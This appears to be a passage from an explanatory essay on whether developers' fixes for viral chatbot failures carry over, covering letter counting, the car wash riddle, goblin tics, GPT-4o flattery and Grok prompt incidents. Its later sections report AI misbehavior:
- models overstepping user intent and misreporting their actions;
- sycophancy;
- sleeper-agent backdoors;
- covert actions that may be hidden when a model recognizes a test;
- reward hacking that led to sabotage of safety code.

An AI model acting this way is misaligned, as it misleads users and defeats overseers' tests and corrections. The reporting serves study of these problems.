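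This evidence consists of screenshots of selected failures. Rabe and colleagues say the failures weren't hard to find, but they don't report how often the chatbots succeeded. They also present screenshots from January 2026, in which recent models fail on odd spellings, as evidence that developers trained those models on the strawberry question. Developers may have done so, but as with "cranberry", an unreliable counting skill would also explain the failures, since odd spellings break into unusual tokens. The blogger minimaxir's repeated trials, in which most models also did well on "blueberry", suggest that most developers hadn't taught their models only one answer.

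A model can also count correctly despite having memorized a wrong answer. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) gives an example from a small Microsoft reasoning model whose reasoning training used only math problems. Asked how many r's are in "strawberrry", spelled with an extra r, the model wrote more than once that "strawberry" has two. It wavered between three and four, numbered the letters several times, and correctly answered four. This is a single example, published because it impressed the researchers, but it shows how a general habit of working step by step could fix the strawberry failure without any training examples about letters.

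Small models without that habit do very badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested letter counting on open models such as Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave the same number for every word, usually one, so they would have scored nearly full marks on a test that used only words with one r. These models are older and smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so we can't infer from their scores how ChatGPT would do.

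### Would it also drive to buy a gift card?

A model that always answers "drive" would get the car wash question right. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be there, or because it tends to answer "drive" to any walk-or-drive question. They published the first version of their study in March 2026 and later revised it, with tests on commercial models from July.

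The researchers began with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they could read off the exact probability that such a model gives to each answer. They put the question to each model, added the word "Final:", and measured the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "WALK" minus the logarithm of the probability of "DRIVE", so it is positive when the model prefers walking. They calculated it at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should affect the answer.

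If a model's decision depended on the car having to be there, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and the curve would be flat. None of the seven curves was flat. Every model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, and the need for the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, first preferred driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash.

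Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the 100-meter question. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but it had not treated the car as a requirement either. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, with positive scores favoring walking. That 3.5-point move toward driving still left "walk" more than 100 times as probable as "drive". GPT-OSS-120B moved about as far, 3 points, from 0.9 to −2.1. It got the question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

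This model did much worse on a broader set of 500 prompts than on the viral question, so a user who tried only the viral question might have thought that OpenAI had repaired it. Li and colleagues wrote 142 of the prompts as questions in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting choice, and tested 14 models on each question ten times. In the car wash type, which they call presence constraints, something has to be at the destination. In other types, the chosen means can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), the place doesn't offer the service (tire repair at a gas station), or the store is closed. The models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other types. GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7% on presence constraints, the second-lowest result. The two tests differ, since the first forced an immediate answer and the second let models write freely.

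The 500 prompts also included versions without the requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on those. This suggested that some models were just choosing the cautious option. However, these versions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other wording changes could have caused the drop.

### One hundred minimal pairs

To remove that doubt, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs, each made of two versions of a question that differ by one small edit that reverses the right answer. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. In the active version, an unstated requirement makes the cautious choice correct, while in the removed version that requirement no longer applies and the convenient choice is correct.

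Five people rated every version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version, and if two further people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed the questions before any model answered them, then asked ten models each one seven times. They defined four measures:

- p_A is the share of answers that pick the cautious choice in the active version, where it is right.
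- p_R is the share that pick the cautious choice in the removed version, where it is wrong.
- Selectivity, S = p_A − p_R, measures how far the answer changes when the requirement disappears.
- Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two versions, ½(p_A + 1 − p_R), which works out to (1 + S)/2.

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. It would still get a perfect score on an ordinary test made up only of active questions.

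Claude Opus 4.6 got that perfect score, with p_A = 1.00, but it also made the cautious choice in 18% of its answers to the removed versions. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It ranked first of the ten models on the ordinary score and fourth on balanced accuracy.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
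| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

The margins of error of the top five models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. It is much more certain that the ordinary score made all ten models look better than they were, because each applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than it missed one that was. The human figures are somewhat inflated too, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

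We would expect over-application if developers had trained against the car wash failure with one-sided examples, but it isn't evidence that they did, because a model with a general tendency to be careful would give the same answers. Li and colleagues measured behavior and don't claim to know what caused it, though they note that the viral question may have raised p_A by getting into the training data.

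A further analysis, not planned in advance, covered only the 16 pairs of the car wash type. The average p_A for these was 0.73, compared with 0.92 or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on the car, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a p_A of 1.00 on these pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 had 0.96. These models clearly handle more than the one famous example, and most of their remaining errors are unnecessary caution. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is true of GPT-5.4 but too broad for the best models.

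### Prompt fixes on the same pairs

A fix that only makes a model more cautious will raise its ordinary score without changing its selectivity. Li and colleagues therefore used the pairs to test three added instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps and resources. They committed to these 12 comparisons in advance, and only one showed an improvement in selectivity that held up after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, from an already high level.

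Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its p_A hardly changed because it was already high, but its p_R rose by 0.05. Another instruction, outside the planned 12, was even less successful. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if the requirement nearly always applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. An ordinary test would have missed this drop because the model's p_A barely changed.

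On the 500 prompts, the list of conditions had raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but it fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where the requirement applied. GPT-5.4 improved both on those questions and on the ones where the requirement didn't apply. The two sets differ in format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference made the gain disappear.

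This also weakens the case for Jo's STAR template. Jo asked only the question where driving is the right answer, so a template that just made Claude favor driving would have produced the same scores, but the logged reasoning suggests it did more than that.

The grading can also go wrong. When Li and colleagues gave an AI grader a description of the hidden requirement along with each answer, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to questions with that requirement removed as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question and the correct answer.

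### Noticing the problem and acting on it

A fix might fail to carry over because the model doesn't know the fact it needs in a similar case, or because it knows the fact but doesn't use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests full of numbers that invite a calculation, such as a request for a plan that depends on carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model succeeded only if it pointed out the problem and didn't go on to produce the plan.

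Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that made a strong model fail. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement on CORE-100 when it had to choose between two options, but it avoided only 27.2% of the traps in which a tool lacked a necessary property. Evidently, a model that chooses correctly between walking and driving won't always question a plan when nobody has offered an alternative.

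Many models noticed the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this in 44.0% of its answers. Wu and colleagues retested such cases from four models, either revealing the trap or asking about the fact without the surrounding task. Each method produced a correct answer in more than 90% of the cases. Revealing the trap gives away most of the answer, but asking about the fact alone is a reasonable check that the model already had the knowledge. If it did, training it on more facts about car washes or spoons wouldn't help much.

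Wu and colleagues also found that one added instruction could reduce the failures a lot. They tried three on two models, and all three helped. The best one told the model to check whether the task was feasible before starting. But they tested the instructions only on impossible tasks, so they can't tell whether the models also began to object to possible ones. Given the results on CORE-100, that is the first thing to check.

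### A repair that did carry over

The best evidence that targeted data can improve a general skill comes from *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026). Wang and Chen used reinforcement learning to train small open models from two families, OLMo2 and Qwen3, to solve math and other problems with checkable answers. They then searched the models' attempts for short phrases that signaled likely failure. For instance, when a weak model wrote "Let's recheck" on a grade-school math problem, its final answer was almost always wrong.

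They searched a huge collection of ordinary training text for these phrases and gathered 35 million tokens of passages that contained them. They trained the original model on these passages and repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. Because any extra training might change a model's scores, they did the same with an equal amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1" for comparison.

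The targeted text gave better final accuracy than the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. Most of the gains were small, about 0.5 to 2.5 points, and most settings had only one run. Ten out of 11 would still be unlikely by luck alone, although the settings share some models and text. In some cases, the text also helped a model other than the one whose mistakes were used to choose it. For example, passages chosen using the mistakes of a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model raised Qwen3-4B's score on a mixture of tasks by 1.9 points over the control.

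Wang and Chen started from patterns they found across thousands of the model's own attempts, whereas a typical patch starts from a single question that went viral. To use their method on the car wash failure, a developer would first have to find many other questions that the model gets wrong in the same way.

### Changing how the model reads

A developer can change how the network takes in text instead of adding examples. Rabe and colleagues did this by adding spelling information to each token, taken from its first 16 bytes (the first 16 letters in English text). The change takes almost no extra computing power when the model runs, and it improved general language prediction about as much as using 8% more computing power for training.

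Giving the model access to a word's letters helped with only some spelling tasks. Rabe and colleagues' largest model, with roughly 800 million parameters, got better at naming the letter in a given position (from 10.3% to 16.2%) and at counting letters (from 12.6% to 27.4%). But with or without the change, it failed all 100 questions that asked for a word spelled backwards, typically writing the word forwards instead. The researchers trained their models from scratch and haven't tried adding the change to a finished one, so it may not be available as a quick patch.

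*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a more radical change, in which researchers converted a finished model with 27 billion parameters to read individual bytes instead of tokens. Without step-by-step reasoning, its average on 15 tasks with Chinese characters rose from 54.4% to 64.0%. But counting remained weak, and the model lost some of its knowledge of how characters sound and how many strokes they have. Letting the original model reason before answering helped far more, raising its average to 87.8%. The converted model with reasoning was barely better, at 89.1%. Tokenization therefore explains only part of the trouble with counting, because a model that reads every letter can still count badly when it has to answer without reasoning.

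### Which fixes are likely to carry over?

Wang and Chen found that their method worked best on specific operations. Before the repair, Qwen3-4B had failed in all 56 attempts that contained the phrase "the inverse of A", which refers to a matrix operation. Afterwards it succeeded in about half of 2,219 such attempts. In attempts containing "Let's recheck", the small OLMo2 model's success rate rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, although it used the phrase almost four times as often after the repair. The repaired Qwen model may also have used the matrix operation on easier questions, so its success rates before and after aren't quite comparable. A plausible explanation for the difference between the two phrases is that a text can demonstrate the correct procedure for an operation, whereas rechecking helps only if the model can find its own mistake.

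By this standard, letter counting is a good candidate for repair, because the procedure is always the same and examples are easy to generate and check. The car wash failure is a worse candidate. Each errand has its own requirement, and the model usually knows the relevant fact already, so a developer has to train the habit of checking for requirements, which is closer to "Let's recheck" than to matrix algebra.

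The training examples should also affect how far a fix carries over. Conde and colleagues' model did well on test words that weren't in its new training, because it had practiced counting r's in thousands of other words. The training didn't include counting a's, and the model got no better at that. For questions like the car wash, variety alone isn't enough, and the examples should include cases in which the usual answer is wrong. Li and colleagues didn't train any models on their pairs, so this recommendation is an inference from how the models failed.

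Timing puts most patches at a disadvantage, because a developer who needs to fix a viral failure within a week can only work with the finished model. In Wang and Chen's experiments with the OLMo2 model, adding the targeted text before mid-training, a stage that uses text rich in reasoning, led to grade-school math scores 2.0 points higher than adding the neutral text. When they added the text to the finished model instead, the difference was only 0.6 points. On a mixture of tasks, the finished model did worse after extra training on either kind of text than it did without any.

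Training on more targeted text can lower a model's scores. Before any reinforcement learning, 35 million tokens of it raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight math and science tests from 37.5% to 40.5%, but 100 million tokens lowered the average to 35.2%, and a billion lowered it to 18.8%. A developer who retested only the publicized question could easily miss such a decline.

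## Do fixes for publicized misbehavior remove the cause?

A model that miscounts letters lacks a skill that its developer has to teach it. A chatbot that flatters its users or keeps bringing up goblins can answer normally, but something has pushed it into the habit. A symptom fix for such behavior suppresses the output but leaves its cause in place, as when a line in the system prompt bans a word. A cause fix changes what produced the output, which may be a reward used in training, a source of data or an instruction.

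A misbehavior's cause often has a cause of its own, so a fix can remove the first and leave the second. For example, a chatbot may flatter people because its training rewarded flattery, and the reward may have favored flattery because users click "thumbs up" when a chatbot agrees with them. If the developer removes that reward, users will still like agreement, so another reward based on their clicks may bring the flattery back.

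A tester can check a prompt fix by deleting the added instruction and seeing whether the behavior returns. Testers can't delete a round of training from a finished model, so they have to look for the behavior in situations that the training didn't cover.

### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

The most complete public account of such a chain is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains the creature ban in the Codex prompt. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

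Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere in ChatGPT.

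The prompt explains some of this, but it doesn't mention creatures, and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher.

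This is good evidence, but it is a correlation. The percentage counts datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The signal may have favored a playful style in general, in which goblins were common. OpenAI also doesn't describe training a second model without the signal for comparison.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's responses as example answers for later training, so a word rewarded in one round can appear in the examples for the next. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most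 uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking without changing the model. For future training, it removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Both training changes address the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, because by then the habit was in the model and no longer depended on the prompt.

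For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI therefore fell back on treating the symptom, instructing the model never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the line twice in the published prompt. OpenAI was open about what the line did and published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creature references back.

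Publicity seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation but not its repair. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired first reported the instruction on a Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. OpenAI had retired Nerdy more than a month earlier.

It is unclear whether the goblin references returned in later models. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, the last model trained before the fixes aimed at the cause, so it can't show whether those fixes worked. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and user complaints up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The complaints they discuss about GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations, not goblins. This is a mild sign that goblin references are no longer conspicuous,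 but the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 wasn't conspicuous at first either.

The data filter also removes only known creature words. If OpenAI still trains models on their predecessors' responses, some other phrase could spread in the same way.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Before Anthropic's rule against praising questions, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day, but the version lasted only a few days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy usually means a tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.

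OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm quickly, without removing its cause. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the cause, and OpenAI didn't need to know which change was to blame. But it also discarded everything else in the update, including the work on memory and fresher data.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but thought it notable that OpenAI had posted it at all.

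OpenAI gave a second, more specific explanation on 2 May. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This suggests that the tendency already existed and the update allowed it to show. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements like those in the goblin audit, so the cause of the flattery is less well established.

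The second explanation accounts more convincingly for why OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so it couldn't catch a model whose fault was telling people what they like to hear.

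OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a launch. It also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The model's August 2025 system card said that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training, so the company had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In samples of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The conversation figures are better evidence, because a model trained to score well with one kind of grader may do well on a similar test without improving as much elsewhere. All these figures come from OpenAI.

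Outside research suggests that the original pressure toward flattery remains. A review by Wu and colleagues cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The review also cites an older study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses matching a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings. A developer that trains on people's preferences is therefore likely to keep running into this problem and has to counteract it in every new model.

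Standard benchmarks may not show whether a fix has removed the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, but their standard benchmark scores stayed the same.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy in Anthropic's automated audit and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average covers about 4,000 test investigations. Both scores are low, but they are ratings Anthropic's auditing program gave its own test conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's percentages or with the 49%. Developers' own tests point to less sycophancy, but no single series of tests shows how much it has changed since April 2025.

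### Was Grok's system prompt the cause?

In OpenAI's two cases, the prompt edits addressed the symptoms but not the causes, which lay in training. xAI has blamed several of Grok's worst episodes on the prompt. If that is right, editing the prompt removed the cause in those cases.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A standing instruction would explain why the topic appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

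If one instruction produced Grok's answers, deleting it removes their immediate cause. But somebody had been able to insert it, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. The problem therefore recurred because of the company's procedures. After the May episode, xAI published its prompts on GitHub, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

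In July Grok posted antisemitic tropes on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first guessed that the cause was a published line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI blamed other lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, a careful reader of the archive, had picked the wrong line. He couldn't find the text xAI quoted anywhere in the published history of the prompts, so outsiders had to take xAI's word for the cause.

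The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, raised a more basic objection. He thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On this view, the instruction was only the trigger, and training had left Grok unusually easy to trigger. If so, xAI's edit would stop this episode but wouldn't prevent another one set off by a different instruction. Bicking didn't report a test, but an easy one would be to put the same lines into the prompts of several models and compare the results.

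Two problems in Grok 4, released that month, came even less directly from instructions. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web because it had none and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", so publicity about one failure caused another. When asked what it thought about a topic, the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, but knew that xAI had made it and tried to align its answer with the company.

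xAI dealt with both through the prompt. It told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It later added "even when asked" to the instruction about identity, which suggests that the first wording had left a gap. On xAI's own account, nobody had instructed Grok to consult Musk's opinions, so the new line countered a habit of the model and was a symptom fix. The surname problem is harder to classify. A prompt can't remove the memes from the web, but it can stop Grok from searching for them, which is probably as close to the cause as xAI could get.

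### From a cautious prompt to training

Developers sometimes start by treating the symptom and later replace that fix with training. OpenAI tests whether its models overwrite a user's files or changes while working on a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that earlier models were given extra instructions to be careful, both in the tests and in the released products. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone, but matched it on completing the task without destroying anything.

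That counts as a successful replacement, since the behavior hardly changed when OpenAI removed the instructions. But it fixed only one form of overstepping. The same document reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates were low.

The broader problem came back in a later model. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its authorized target in the OpenAI test that GPT-5.6 Sol often failed. But in September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. It had reportedly improved on laziness. The article doesn't give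 a cause for the regression, but training a model to persist might also teach it not to stop and ask.

A fix in one version doesn't automatically protect the next, because developers change the training each time. OpenAI's new safeguard was at the launch stage. It released GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

### Does training remove a behavior or hide it?

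Retraining changes the model itself, but it may not remove the cause of the misbehavior. If a developer trains a model only on the situations in which people caught it misbehaving, the model may learn to behave well in those situations and keep misbehaving elsewhere. Researchers have tested this with misbehavior more serious than the goblin case.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, using example answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them.

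The hidden behavior survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its cue more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but continued when the real cue appeared. The training would have looked successful to the testers. A developer who trains against the exact prompts that users have publicized runs a similar risk.

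The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues showed that good behavior after safety training doesn't prove that the bad behavior is gone. It didn't show that ordinary misbehavior resists training in the same way. The researchers planted the behavior on purpose and tied it to a cue, whereas GPT-4o's flattery appeared in all kinds of conversations. The models they tested are also old by now.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take what they called covert actions, which are deliberate efforts to withhold or distort information that matters to the task. They taught two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written principles against such conduct and to reason about them before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to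 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

A thirtyfold drop on unfamiliar tests is much better evidence of a general fix than success on the training examples. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers removed these thoughts from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognized the test. The experiment couldn't show how much, and the rates in real use could be higher than 0.4%. This problem hardly arises with goblins, since a model has no reason to hide a verbal tic from a tester.

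Another experiment from Anthropic, published in November 2025, is closer to the goblin case because the misbehavior began with a reward. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Further training on chat-like conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

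One remedy kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop most of the wider misbehavior. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying, so the reward no longer strengthens a general habit of breaking rules. Preventing the cheating also worked, but that requires developers to know about the flaw in the reward before they train the model. OpenAI, for example, learned about its goblin problem too late to prevent it in GPT-5.5.

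## How does publicity spoil a test question?

Contamination means that a test question or its answer was in the data a model learned from. Exam boards prevent the same problem by keeping papers secret until the day of the exam. Nobody can keep a viral question secret, because it spreads only when people publish it, usually with a screenshot of the wrong answer and an explanation of the right one.

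### How the question reaches the model

Most of the exposure probably comes from the web text used in the first round of training. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, Willison noted that Anthropic gives its training cutoff as June 2026, so the model's training data can include four months of posts about the car wash question.

Test questions can also enter the training data through user conversations. When a failure goes viral, many people type the question into the chatbot, complain about the answer and supply the correct one. OpenAI trains partly on material from its users, so someone who tests ChatGPT in the app may be adding the test to the training data.

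Developers also pay contractors to write questions and good answers for post-training. A contractor asked for tricky questions may well think of the ones in the news without being told to include them. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. An answer can also pass from one model to the next through reused responses, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

A system with live search can find a published answer even if its model never trained on it. This spoils the test as badly as contamination does. Strictly speaking, contamination means the answer was in the model's training data, whereas here it is in the system's input. Coding tests have a similar weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied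 solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

A model can learn a question by any of these routes without anyone trying to cheat, so its developer can truthfully say that it did not train the model for that question.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of skill once the answer has been publicized, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model that has the skill answers correctly 95% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. A tester who thinks both cases equally likely and then gets a correct answer should be about 90% sure that the model has the skill, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90. Now suppose the answer is all over the web, and a model without the skill gets it right 90% of the time. The same correct answer should leave the tester only about 51% sure, barely above the 50% they started with.

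### When the model learns the wrong answer

Publicity also spreads the mistake. Nearly every article about the strawberry failure quotes a chatbot's claim that the word has two r's, and a model trained to continue text learns from wrong statements as well as right ones.

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which a wrong answer interferes with correct reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, was asked how many r's are in "strawberry". It spelled out the word, numbered the letters and found three. Then it wrote that it had thought there were two, and started again. It reached three again several times, but at one point wrote, "I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". Its final answer was three.

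Dang and colleagues call the remembered "two" an internal bias, a guess that the model forms from the question before reasoning about it. To measure such guesses, they made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. On letter-counting questions in Chinese, R1's most common guess was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for its answers after reasoning. The three models they tested wrote 21% to 32% more on the half of these questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

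The question itself seems to keep prompting the same guess. When the researchers deleted the question from a smaller model's input as soon as the model reached an answer, the reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on harder problems.

The paper only partly supports the idea that the guess comes from training data. Its main evidence is an experiment in which the researchers planted guesses in the same smaller model. They took 500 letter-counting questions on which its guesses were already close, wrote 50 differently worded false statements about each, and trained the model on them. It then got 83.4% of those questions right, compared with 89.5% after training on unrelated false statements, and its responses were 28% longer. Fifty rewordings of a wrong count reasonably imitate what a viral joke adds to the web.

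The researchers also did the reverse with the 500 questions on which the guesses were furthest off. Training on true statements about those questions gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 67.0% after training on true statements about other questions. The model had only read the answers and had not practiced counting, so a tester who reused those questions would have mistaken the higher score for better counting.

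Dang and colleagues don't trace R1's "two" to the viral posts, and the posts can't be the original cause, because chatbots made the mistake before people joked about it. The unaltered small model that Rabe and colleagues trained also answered "2", although its training text was released in 2023, a year before the joke spread. That was a single prompt, but it shows that a model can give this answer without having read about the failure. The posts may have made later models more likely to answer "two", though nobody has demonstrated this.

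### Old riddles with new premises

Classic riddles have been public for far longer than any chatbot failure. In a medieval one, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. The web is full of solutions. If a tester changes the riddle so that the farmer has only a goat and the boat holds them both, they can cross together. Chatbots in 2024 were notorious for adding unnecessary trips to the answer.

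Other models have also failed the altered surgeon riddle that Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025), Soffer and colleagues stated in the riddle that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

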